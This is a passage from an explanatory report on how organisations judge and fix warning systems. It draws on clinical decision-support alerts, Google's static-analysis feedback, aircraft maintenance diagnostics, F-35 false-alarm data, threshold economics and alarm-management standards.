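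The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how many comments led to a repair. The study therefore shows that comments can reveal serious faults quickly, but not how often they do.

### Choosing which comments to read first

Mass General Brigham receives roughly 440 override comments per working day. The team spends about an hour a day reading them, or eight seconds per comment, and up to another half hour on closer clinical review. An organisation with fewer staff would need a way to decide which comments to read first.

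Many override comments explain the override rather than complain about the alert. Rubins and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 override comments and 100 comments from the links. About 22% gave a clinical reason for the override, such as "Patient discharging today". Another 19% said the alert should not have appeared, and 14% said it had gone to the wrong person. In 12%, the alert was wrong because it could not read the relevant information, such as a spoken instruction. The team's daily email contains only override comments, so clinical reasons probably make up a larger share of it.

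*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the comments users left when overriding alerts could identify faulty rules at Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham). Of 282 rules that had produced alerts, 120 had at least ten override comments. For each of these 120, a reviewer compared up to 50 comments with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

The reviewer and a colleague classified 62 of the 120 rules as broken, meaning at least one alert had contradicted the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as intended but did not account for important information in the record. For example, one rule called for blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, even if they used it only as eye drops.

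The researchers then tried three ways to bring these 75 faulty rules to the top of a list:

| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.49 |
| Share of comments with annoyed words or punctuation | 16 | 0.72 |
| Share of comments a trained classifier selected | 17 | 0.74 |

A random order would put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20 and have an area under the curve of 0.5, so the number of comments did not help identify faulty rules. This is probably because users often comment to explain a decision about the patient, even when the alert works properly.

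Annoyed comments were a much better guide. Typical ones included "you are stupid" and, about another alert that had left out the drug, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!". The classifier, a simple statistical program, did slightly better than the word list, but someone first had to label ten comments for each rule by hand. The word list is probably the better choice for a small organisation.

A rule counted as "broken" after a single wrong alert, so the figure of 62 does not measure how often the rules went wrong. Nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. The researchers built the word list from comments at their own hospitals, and staff elsewhere may express annoyance differently. Partners decided to read every comment and use the list only to highlight the annoyed ones.

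Sorting reports can't help if users write nothing useful in them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users entered text for fewer than 0.5% of the overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

### Summaries by a language model

A language model can read far more comments than a small team. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tried this at Vanderbilt, where users left 85,886 comments in a year. They gave GPT-4 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked it to summarise the main reasons for overriding each one. Two doctors wrote their own summaries of the same comments. Five experts then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

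| Average rating | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (nothing in the summary that is absent from the comments) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Completeness (no important topic missing) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Usefulness for improving the alert | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The experts found no invented content in GPT-4's summaries. The difference in completeness was statistically significant, though a score of 3.4 is only slightly above neutral. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably leave out less.

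The study did not test whether a summary helps anyone find a broken alert. A summary of the main reasons could easily omit the one comment that reveals a fault, like the comment about carvedilol. It may be safer to have a model first pick out every comment that disputes a fact, such as "patient is already on this drug", and then summarise the rest. Staff could check the disputed facts against the record and read a random sample of the other comments to see what the model missed.

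### Google's "Not useful" button

Google uses automated checks that look for likely errors in code without running it. A system called Tricorder shows the warnings while a colleague reviews the code. The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to correct the problem, and either of them can click "Not useful" to object to the warning. An objection automatically opens a report for the team that maintains the check, so nobody has to work out where to send it.

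*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the company's own account, reports that in January 2018 reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. If a check's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the Tricorder team disables the check until its authors improve it.

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), the original paper on the system, gives two other reasons for disabling a check: it slows the system down, or nobody fixes the problems people report with it. Hospitals and factories could also adopt the second rule. Sadowski and colleagues found that the threat of removal, together with pride in their work, made the people who wrote the checks keen to fix them.

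Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the programmer chooses not to act on it, even if the warning is correct. This definition makes sense when the problem is the wording. One check warned programmers that they had passed too many values to a function that fills in a text template. About once a week, someone reported a correct warning as wrong because they didn't realise that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. When the team added this to the message, the reports stopped. For another check, misunderstood wording accounted for 75% of the reports.

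The definition works less well when a missed fault can injure someone. In the invented example, 70% of warnings are false. If operators objected to even a small share of these, a 10% limit could shut down a system that finds 150 of the 200 faults. Google can accept a stricter limit because programmers also test their code, and the company can usually replace faulty server software cheaply.

Other simple counts have weaknesses too. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* (Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues) points out that counting a check's warnings rewards noisy checks, and says that the share of warnings programmers fix is not an ideal measure either. In a hospital or factory, a high "Not useful" count is a good reason to investigate a warning, but deciding whether to change or retire it also requires data on outcomes.

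### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

Users can see a false alarm, but nothing on their screen prompts them to report a missing alert. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that malfunctioned for more than three years before anyone noticed.

The alert concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. It reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Existing patients kept the old code, so their doctors continued to receive reminders, but doctors of new patients received none.

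For the first year the fault had no effect, because new patients were not yet due for a reminder. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013 one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert on test patients, but it did not appear. The hospital corrected the fault the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 9,800 alerts were missing by then, although one patient can account for several.

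They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped appearing for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to its rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. The reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued to work.

By contrast, users complained immediately when a software upgrade caused too many alerts, including a reminder that a two-month-old boy was due for a mammogram.

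The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. User reports had revealed malfunctions to 24 of them, but only 6 had found any by reviewing data on the alerts' performance. The officers volunteered through a mailing list, so the figures may not represent all US hospitals, but they suggest that many hospitals depend on user reports, which are a poor way to find missing alerts.

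Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. Users had reported 37 of them, and staff or researchers had found 17 by examining how often alerts appeared. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true share of failures to appear is probably higher, since many of the cases came from interviews with people who already knew about the malfunctions.

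In one of the 68 cases, a hospital lost its connection to an outside service that advised doctors on whether a scan was appropriate. The alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none for four days. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring detected the fault.

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) looked for similar faults in five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. Three involved missing alerts, including a flu vaccination reminder that staff had forgotten to switch on for two winters.

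The search also took effort. An expert picked out 21 unusual patterns by eye. Eight turned out to be expected changes, and nine remained unexplained. Control charts were suitable for 19 of the 21 patterns and detected 18 of those, but they also raised 44 other alerts.

Counting alerts works best for common ones. An alert that normally appears 100 times a day has almost certainly failed if it is absent for a day, but one that averages three appearances a month will be absent for about one month in twenty by chance. For rare alerts, it is better to run regular tests with artificial cases that should trigger them, especially after a software update. The amiodarone fault was found this way, though only by accident.

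Alert counts can also miss faults, because a rule that has been faulty since its first day may produce a steady count. Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 had existed from the start. Comments can reveal such faults when they cause false alarms, so an organisation needs both methods.

### What reports leave out

Even when users notice a miss, they may report it less readily than a false alarm. Suppose operators in the invented example report 10% of the 350 false alarms but 2% of the 50 misses. The organisation receives 35 reports of false alarms and one of a miss. False alarms then appear 35 times as common as misses, when they are seven times as common. A manager who relied on these reports might raise the threshold and cause more misses.

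A change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. If reports of false alarms fall from 35 to 20, the system may have improved, or operators may have given up on reporting or begun to fear blame. An organisation can't use reports to estimate the false-alarm rate unless it knows what share of false alarms operators report.

Over-reliance is even less likely to appear in reports, because an operator who wrongly trusts a warning sees no reason to complain about it or open the override box.

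Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, found possible examples in a trial of an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert offered doctors a drug order with the box already ticked. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors wrote 98 comments, many about why the drug was unsuitable or the alert came at a bad time.

The researchers also examined eight orders that doctors later cancelled as errors. In four of them, the patient had alerted the doctor. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there seemed to have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the record.

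These doctors may have trusted the recommendation too much or simply clicked the wrong button. Patients found the mistakes by reading their own records. With a pump, no patient is there to notice a mistake, so if an operator wrongly orders a new bearing, the first person to find out may be the technician who inspects the old one.

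## Using what maintenance staff find

When a technician opens an old bearing, the wear can show whether the warning was right. The technician may also find a real fault in a different part from the one replaced. Developers can learn from these findings only if someone links each removed part to the warning that led to its removal.

### How equipment detects its own faults

A *built-in test* is a check that a machine runs on its own parts. For example, a computer may write a pattern to its memory at start-up and read it back. Some tests run continuously, and others run only when a technician starts them. If a test fails, the machine stores a fault code and may show a warning.

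*Condition monitoring* tracks measurements such as temperature, pressure and vibration over time. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) explains that some of the quantities inside a device usually change before it fails. Staff who record these quantities can sometimes prevent the failure, and can investigate it more easily if it happens. Aircraft engines send such data to the ground by satellite. *A Methodology for the Diagnostic of Aircraft Engine Based on Indicators Aggregation* (2014) describes a system in which a person has to confirm an anomaly before the airline receives a maintenance recommendation, because even an inspection that delays no flight costs money.

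*Predictive maintenance* uses similar measurements to estimate whether a part will fail soon, so that staff can replace it before it does. The failure may be weeks away, so an inspection today can't fully settle whether the prediction was right.

### From the display to the workshop

In an invented case, an airliner's display shows a low-pressure warning for hydraulic pump 2 for eleven seconds during a climb. The crew reports it in the logbook. After landing, maintenance opens a work order, and a technician runs the pump's built-in test, which passes. The manual lists the pump, the pressure sensor and a connector as possible causes. The aircraft is due to leave in 50 minutes and there is a spare pump, so the technician fits it, sees no warning and closes the work order with "pump replaced, test OK". Five weeks later, a workshop in another country tests the old pump, finds nothing wrong and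 returns it to stock.

Most of the evidence was lost along the way. The fault code was too vague to distinguish between three possible causes. The technician tested the pump on the ground, although *Finding faults* (2021), a review of fault diagnosis research, reports that signs of a fault are often hard to detect when an aircraft is parked or taxiing. The successful test after the replacement proved little, because the old pump had passed the same test. The workshop didn't know that the warning had lasted eleven seconds during a climb, so it ran its standard test. It stored the result in its own database, and the airline's records still suggest that the pump was faulty.

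The airline can't keep an aircraft on the ground for the five weeks the workshop takes, but it can close the work order and leave the outcome of the warning open until the result arrives.

Technicians under time pressure may replace one part after another until the warning clears. *CAMB* (2025), a test of language models' knowledge of aircraft maintenance, includes the record of an airliner whose weather radar showed clouds in clear skies. Maintenance staff replaced the radar's control panel and its transceiver, the unit that sends and receives the signal, but the next crew reported the same problem. At the following stop, staff found burn marks where the antenna met its drive unit and replaced both. The false clouds did not return. The first two parts they replaced were in working order, but the crew's complaint was correct.

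Nine days after the first report, the same aircraft's radar displayed a failure code. This time staff moved the transceiver to another aircraft, and the fault moved with it, which showed that the transceiver was the cause. A swap like this is much better evidence than fitting a new part and waiting, as long as someone records what happened on both machines.

Repeated faults are easier to see across a whole fleet. Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar's First AI Tool* describes software that groups logbook entries about the same component so that technicians can spot a recurring defect early. According to Aircraft IT (2025), TUI Airline is working with more than 20 airlines and the software's developers to improve it.

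### Why "no fault found" does not mean "false alarm"

When staff remove a part because of a warning and the part passes its tests in the workshop, the result is called *no fault found*. The warning may have been false, but there are other explanations.

One is an intermittent fault, which *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022) defines as a fault that does not always produce a faulty output. Suppose a cracked solder joint shows up in one workshop test in ten. A single test will miss it 90% of the time, and the workshop would need 29 independent tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

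More tests won't help if they don't reproduce service conditions. A joint that opens only at −40°C will pass any number of tests at room temperature. Workshop tests may also lack the vibration, electrical load or neighbouring equipment that triggered the fault.

A third explanation is that the technician removed the wrong part, as happened with the radar.

A warning that disappears on its own is just as ambiguous. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (2020) notes that it could have been a false alarm or an intermittent fault. Counting recurrences can help. *Finding faults* describes fault-protection software on a Mars rover that counts them to judge how persistent or serious a fault is.

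In another invented case, staff remove 100 parts after warnings and send them to the workshop.

| Result | Parts | Was the warning right? |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop confirms the fault | 60 | Yes |
| Part passes, but soon returns with the same fault | 10 | Almost certainly |
| Part passes and has not returned | 30 | Unknown |

At least 70 of the warnings were right and at most 30 were false, but a manager who treated "no fault found" as "false alarm" would report 40 false alarms.

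The ten returns are unlikely to be due to chance. If 2% of sound parts developed this fault in the same period, staff would expect about one return among the 40. But unless the workshop records serial numbers, it will mistake the returns for ten new failures.

The figure of 70 also depends on the workshop having found the fault that the warning described. If the warning concerned an electrical failure and the workshop found a worn seal, the part was defective but the warning remains unconfirmed.

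Staff can learn more about the other 30 warnings by checking the machines the parts came from. Suppose the warning comes back on eight of these machines after staff have fitted a new part. They may have removed the wrong part, or something may keep causing a false warning, like the loose sensor bracket on pump 14. Technicians investigate and find a real fault in a neighbouring part on five machines and a misreading sensor on the other three. Staff now know that at least 75 warnings were right and at least three were false, so the share of right warnings is between 75% and 97%.

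This range applies only to warnings that led to a removal. In the main invented example, 150 of 500 warnings were correct. If staff removed parts after 100 of them, and 70 of those were correct, the other 400 would include 80 correct warnings, or 20%. Technicians tend to remove parts they already suspect, so workshop results alone suffer from verification bias.

### False alarms on the F-35

The F-35 fighter has a diagnostic system that stores a code when it detects a possible failure. In its report for the 2015 financial year, the US Defense Department's office for operational testing (DOT&E) compared the system with the requirements set for it.

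| Measure, six months to June 2015 | Required | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of detectable failures correctly detected | 98% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| Share of electronic faults traced to a single part | 90% | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | – | 44 | 16 | 1,079 |

Block 2 aircraft gave a false alarm every 36 minutes of flight on average, and Block 3 aircraft every 11 minutes. The system did better with non-electronic faults. On Block 3 aircraft it traced 79% of them to a single part, above the required 70%.

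The flight hours and false-alarm rate imply only about seven valid maintenance events on Block 3 aircraft, so a few more would have greatly changed the ratio of 1,079 to 1. The Block 2 ratio is more reliable because it reflects about 500 valid events. All the figures were preliminary because the programme's data review board had not finished checking them. By April 2016, Block 3 aircraft were flying half an hour between false alarms, with 19 false alarms per valid event. This was an improvement, but still only a hundredth of the required interval.

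The true false-alarm rate was probably even higher. The programme counted a code as false only if a maintainer signed off a work order stating that the problem had not occurred. Supervisors who recognised a false code could cancel it without opening a work order, and DOT&E found that they regularly did so to save time. The false alarms that staff knew best were therefore the easiest to leave out of the figures. The rule could also overstate the rate if a maintainer could not reproduce an intermittent fault and signed it off as false.

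An organisation can let supervisors quickly cancel codes they believe are false and still count them, for example with one click on "known false code". It should list these codes separately from those that someone has investigated.

Maintainers often ran built-in tests to check whether a code indicated a real fault, and relied on the contractor for more accurate diagnosis. DOT&E warned that poor diagnostics could also make maintainers less sensitive to actual faults, but did not measure whether this had happened.

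The F-35's maintenance software also caused difficulties. According to DOT&E, quoted in FlightGlobal, the software had "pervasive problems with data integrity", and tasks that should have been automatic required manual work. In its report for the 2019 financial year, DOT&E said that new versions were easier to use, but that the software still delayed troubleshooting and the return of broken aircraft to service.

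### Failure reporting and corrective action

A *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS, is a procedure that follows each failure from the first report to a repair or design change that staff have checked. It extends the shared record of warnings to the removed part:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Warning | Exact code, measurements before and after it, operating conditions, what the operator noticed |
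| Work on the machine | Tests before removal, serial numbers of the old and new parts, reason for choosing that part |
| Workshop | Test conditions, result, wear or damage, whether it explains the warning |
| Analysis | Cause, similar cases, evidence for the decision |
| Correction | Change made, person responsible, machines affected, result of the later check |

A review board meets regularly to examine these records. It should include operators, maintenance staff, workshop staff and designers. The board looks for failures with a common cause and asks for more tests where necessary. For example, if the workshop found no fault in a part, the board might ask it to repeat the test in the cold or with vibration. The board assigns each correction to a named person and closes the case only when there is evidence that the correction worked.

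The board also decides how to classify failures, which can change the statistics without changing the equipment. Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* describes DOT&E's criticism of how the programme classified broken nut-plates, the threaded anchors that hold access panels in place. In mid-2013 the programme office reclassified every break from a design fault to damage caused by technicians. This immediately raised the average flight time between design-related failures.

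Suppose an aircraft type has 20 design-related failures in 1,000 flight hours, or one every 50 hours. If the board reclassifies eight of them as handling damage, the figure becomes one every 83 hours. Some technicians may have mishandled the panels, but the board should decide this case by case. If it changes a definition, it should recalculate the earlier figures so that people don't mistake the new definition for an improvement.

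Staff need to check a repair before the machine goes back into service, because a replacement part can introduce new and dangerous false alarms. Aerossurance's *Swedish Stick Shake* (2017) describes an incident in September 2016 on an Avro RJ100 airliner leaving Malmö. Maintenance staff had fitted an airflow sensor with a hidden defect and omitted an important functional test. After take-off, the sensor falsely triggered the stick shaker, which warns pilots of a stall by vibrating the control column, and the stick pusher, which pushes the nose down.

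A repair can also pass its first test and fail later. If a warning used to appear at random on one flight in 20 and the repair did nothing, there is still a 36% chance that the next 20 flights will have no warning. For 60 flights, the chance is about 5%. As a rough guide, staff should wait about three times the usual interval between warnings before they call the repair successful. This works only if the warning is unchanged. If someone has raised its threshold, staff have to check that it still appears when there is a real fault.

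In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice follow one problem from the first warnings to a new design. The problem involved a valve on the 737 MAX that helps to cool hot air taken from the engine. Maintenance messages about this valve had become one of the main causes of disruption to flight schedules across the fleet. The supplier found that the usual cause was a torn seal in the part that moves the valve.

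Boeing then developed an alert that could detect when a seal was beginning to tear. The first version used recordings of whole flights and had a delay of one to two days, so Boeing added a version that runs on the aircraft and alerts in real time. The supplier later modified the valve, and failures became much rarer. The alert no longer makes sense for modified valves, and Boeing is switching it off for airlines that report having fitted them. The switch-off has taken many years so far, partly because so many valves needed the modification. Airlines now want an alert for the new valve, but its failures have less obvious causes.

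In this case, evidence from the workshop led to a better warning and then a better part. Sindewald and colleagues don't report how often the warning was right, so the case is stronger evidence for investigating failed parts than for the warning's accuracy.

### Parts that staff remove before they fail

When staff remove a part because of a prediction, nobody sees whether it would have failed. Boeing says its alerts allow airlines to remove parts before they fail, and that some early removals lead to detailed teardowns, in which engineers disassemble the part.

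Wear found in a teardown does not prove that the part was about to fail, so the workshop also needs to examine similar parts that drew no alert. Suppose engineers open 40 valves that staff removed early because of an alert, and find a torn seal in 30 (75%). They also open 40 valves of similar age from routine overhauls, none of which had drawn an alert, and find a torn seal in 20 (50%). An alert seems more likely when a seal is torn, but many valves evidently keep working with a torn seal, so counting all 30 as prevented failures would exaggerate the benefit.

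Engineers can learn more by running some of the removed valves on a test rig until they fail. If the alert predicted failure within 50 flights and the valves last the equivalent of 400, staff are replacing them too early. If a failure would be harmless, as with a spare pump, the organisation could instead leave the part in service and watch it closely.

Needless removals use up spare parts and working time. Gutschi, Furian and Voessner warn in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Imperfect Predictive Maintenance Models in Discrete Manufacturing* that false or missing alarms can make a production system perform worse. Airbus' *Keeping the fleet flying* (2024) also describes cases with no fault found as costly. It says knowledge from the supplier Liebherr will make predictions more accurate and reduce such cases, but gives no figures.

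*Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges* (Batey, 2026) reports from a London conference that the overwhelming majority of business aviation customers use their manufacturers' predictive maintenance. False alerts remain a concern, and in October 2026 Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

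Maintenance teams can wait for a clear trend before removing a part. Joe Peebles, who works on grounded aircraft at JP Aerotechnics, told NBAA, the US business aviation association, that his team looks for trends that are consistent, worsening and connected to systems that could ground an aircraft. This should avoid many removals after a single odd reading, but it protects less against faults that develop suddenly.

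Sindewald and colleagues write that companies often measure alert performance too early or not at all, and that the part-removal records and logbook entries needed to measure it well are not always available. For a catalogue of thousands of alerts, they propose looking first at how airlines respond to each one. They assume an alert is performing well if airlines usually accept it and complete the work, and badly if airlines reject it or let it expire. After allowing for other explanations, such as a shortage of spare parts, they calculate the positive predictive value and sensitivity of the worst-performing alerts.

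This is a practical way to find alerts that airlines dislike, but it could miss over-reliance. If airlines accepted an alert 95% of the time and half the parts they removed were sound, the alert would score well and nobody would examine it. An organisation that uses this method should therefore also check the workshop results for a random sample of its most widely accepted alerts.

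## Deciding whether to repair, adjust or retire a warning

An organisation should find out why a warning goes wrong before it changes anything. Raising the threshold, for example, would not have fixed the loose sensor bracket on pump 14.

| Cause | Remedy | Check that the remedy worked |
|---|---|---|
| Broken logic or data | Correct the rule, list, sensor or data feed | Artificial cases that should and should not trigger the warning |
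| Wrong recipient or moment | Send it to someone who can act, when they can act | Share of right warnings that lead to action in time |
| Drifted probabilities | Recalibrate | A new reliability table, from later cases |
| Wrong threshold | Move the threshold | Faults lost or gained, set against unnecessary checks |
| Nobody needs the warning | Retire it | Faults among the cases it would have flagged |

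It makes sense to work down the table in order because a broken rule distorts the probabilities, and wrong probabilities lead to a wrong threshold. A broken warning can also look unnecessary. A manager who looked only at overrides might have switched off the beta blocker alert when it just needed carvedilol added to its list.

### Repairing logic and data

User comments often reveal a broken rule when it causes false alarms, but the same kind of error can suppress a warning. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which software did not properly distinguish between ways of taking a drug. Several hospitals had an alert that suggested a beta blocker for certain heart patients who were not taking one. Their lists of beta blockers included timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, so the alert did not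 appear for heart patients whose only beta blocker was the drops.

Another alert suggested stop-smoking treatment for smokers who were not receiving any. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, but in 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One organisation's software automatically added the spray to its list of stop-smoking drugs, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered this only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for it.

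The usual repair is to limit the list to forms of the drug that act on the whole body. Organisations have to decide this drug by drug. One organisation set its duplicate-drug alert to ignore pairs of drugs taken in different ways. This is sensible for a shampoo and a tablet, but the setting also silenced the alert for patients receiving both oral and injected blood thinners, a dangerous combination.

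To test the repaired beta blocker alert, staff could create records for three fictional heart patients: one who takes tablets, one who uses only eye drops and one who uses neither. The alert should appear for the last two. Wright and colleagues also recommend searching for other lists that contain both forms of the same drug, because they found that such lists are often wrong.

### The Mayo Clinic's method

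A rule can work exactly as written and still interrupt the wrong person. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. They used records from January to June 2023.

The researchers first ranked the alerts by number of overrides and plotted each alert's overrides over time. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides were stable for eight of these and had risen sharply for the other three. The researchers then sorted the overrides by hospital, department and type of staff to see where the problem was.

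Next, they showed the results to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could discuss the worst alerts in a single session. The alert overridden most often was a reminder for doctors to verify the list of medicines a patient took at home. It appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode the alert 99% of the time. Four of the eight stable alerts existed to meet regulations, so the hospital could not simply remove them.

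The panel did not recognise one of the rising alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. The researchers therefore interviewed technical staff, who found no error in its logic, and then clinical staff and managers. The alert had risen in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Its designers had intended it for infection control staff, but a later change also showed it to nurses. Nurses at the hospital with most of the overrides felt this surveillance was not their job.

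Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them. The recommendation follows from the cause they found, but they gave no figures from after a redesign. They also did not measure patient outcomes, and left the effects on patients and alert fatigue to future research.

An alert can reach the right person too early. *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls* describes one that recommends exercise for older patients at risk of falling. It appears when a clinician opens the record, sometimes before they have spoken to the patient, and requires an immediate response. Clinicians often cancel or defer it. The suggested remedy is to keep the early reminder but let clinicians act on it later, for example when they enter orders.

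### The threshold rule

Once a warning works and reaches the right person, the organisation can decide how probable a fault has to be before someone should act. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *B* the benefit of acting when there is a fault, after subtracting the cost of the action. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as:

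*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If an unnecessary pump inspection costs 1 and a timely repair saves 9, the threshold for inspecting is a fault probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Operators should inspect the pump at that threshold even though nine out of ten such warnings are false.

Doctors seem to reason in a similar way. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said false positives are tolerable when the danger is more serious.

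The probabilities must be accurate before anyone applies the rule. In the invented reliability table, warnings labelled 20% were correct only 15% of the time. If the threshold for acting were 18%, operators who believed the label would act on warnings they should ignore.

*C* and *B* are hard to estimate, but rough figures are often enough. Acting on a warning with a 15% chance of being right is worthwhile if *B* is more than about 5.7 times *C*, so the organisation only has to judge whether *B* is above or below that multiple. *B* should include only the benefit that the warning adds. If operators would have found half of the faults in time anyway, *B* falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 18%.

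### What it costs to remove warnings

Suppose a manager in the invented example wants fewer false alarms and drops the lowest band, the warnings labelled 20%. This removes 300 of the 500 warnings, 255 of them false and 45 correct. The positive predictive value rises from 30% to 53%.

But the lowest band also contains 45 of the 150 right warnings. The change would leave only 105, and operators at site A currently act on 120. Even if they acted on all 105, they would catch fewer faults than they do now.

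The threshold rule puts a value on this loss. With *C* = 1 and *B* = 9, each fault caught adds 9 and each unnecessary check subtracts 1:

| Invented example | Faults caught | Unnecessary checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 warnings, operators respond as now | 120 | 140 | 940 |
| All 500 warnings, operators act on every one | 150 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 200 warnings, operators act on 80% of right and 40% of false ones | 84 | 38 | 718 |
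| 200 warnings, operators act on every one | 105 | 95 | 850 |

Operators would do better than they do now only if they acted on all 105 correct warnings and fewer than five of the 95 false ones. That is unlikely, even if fewer interruptions made them more attentive.

The table leaves out the burden of the interruption itself. If operators respond at the same rates in every band, dropping the lowest band loses 222 units of benefit and spares them 300 warnings. That would be worthwhile only if reading a warning were at least about three quarters as burdensome as an unnecessary check, which is implausible for an hour-long pump inspection but quite possible for a drug alert that takes as long to read as to resolve. Dropping the band would also be reasonable if the benefit of a repair were only four times the burden of a check, or if operators had time for just 200 checks a month.

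Another option is to show weak warnings less prominently, for example in a list that operators read once per shift. The evidence for quieter alerts is limited. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found positive results in every study of alerts that do not interrupt, but none of those studies was a randomised trial. Making an alert more forceful has risks. The same review mentions that an alert doctors could hardly bypass led to clinically important delays in treatment.

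Efforts to remove nuisance alerts can disable a warning almost entirely, as happened in Guam before a fatal air accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a radar system there that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low. According to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff deliberately changed the system's settings to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. The new settings, prepared in March 1993, restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar, which left it inactive in almost all of Guam's airspace.

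On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its approach to Guam and hit a hill. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. With its original settings, the warning system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact, enough time for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to climb, according to the investigators' conclusions in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

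The investigators considered the crew's errors the probable cause and the inhibited warning a contributing factor. They also found the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate. The nuisance alerts were a real problem, but the fix also removed almost every useful warning. Testing the new settings on a simulated low approach would have shown this.

### Warnings nobody needs

Some warnings are accurate but call for no action. ISA-18.2, a standard for process plants such as refineries and chemical works, was first issued by the International Society of Automation (ISA) in 2009. It defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens (2021), a supplier of control systems, concludes that if the operator does not need to respond, the alarm should not exist.

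Plants review their alarms in a process called *rationalisation*. For each alarm, staff record the threshold, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how urgent the response is. If they cannot name an action, they have a good reason to remove the alarm. Later staff can also use the record to see why an alarm exists, which makes them less likely to remove it by mistake.

The review continues after the alarm is in use. In ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), monitoring measures how the alarms perform, assessment compares the results with the plant's targets, and an audit also examines whether staff follow the procedures, including those for approving changes. ISA warns that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and plant conditions change, or if nobody controls changes to the alarms. Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per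 the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* lists authorising additions, changes and deletions as a separate stage in an alarm's life.

A British guide, EEMUA 191, covers similar ground. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published it in 1999, and the current edition is *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA, 2024). There is also an international standard, IEC 62682 (second edition, IEC, 2022).

According to Emerson, another supplier, all three documents say an operator can manage at most about 12 new alarms an hour over the long term, a figure based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them. Exceeding this limit is a useful warning sign, but staying below it doesn't show that the warnings are good. If all 500 warnings in the invented example went to one control room, they would average only 0.7 an hour, even though 70% of them are false.

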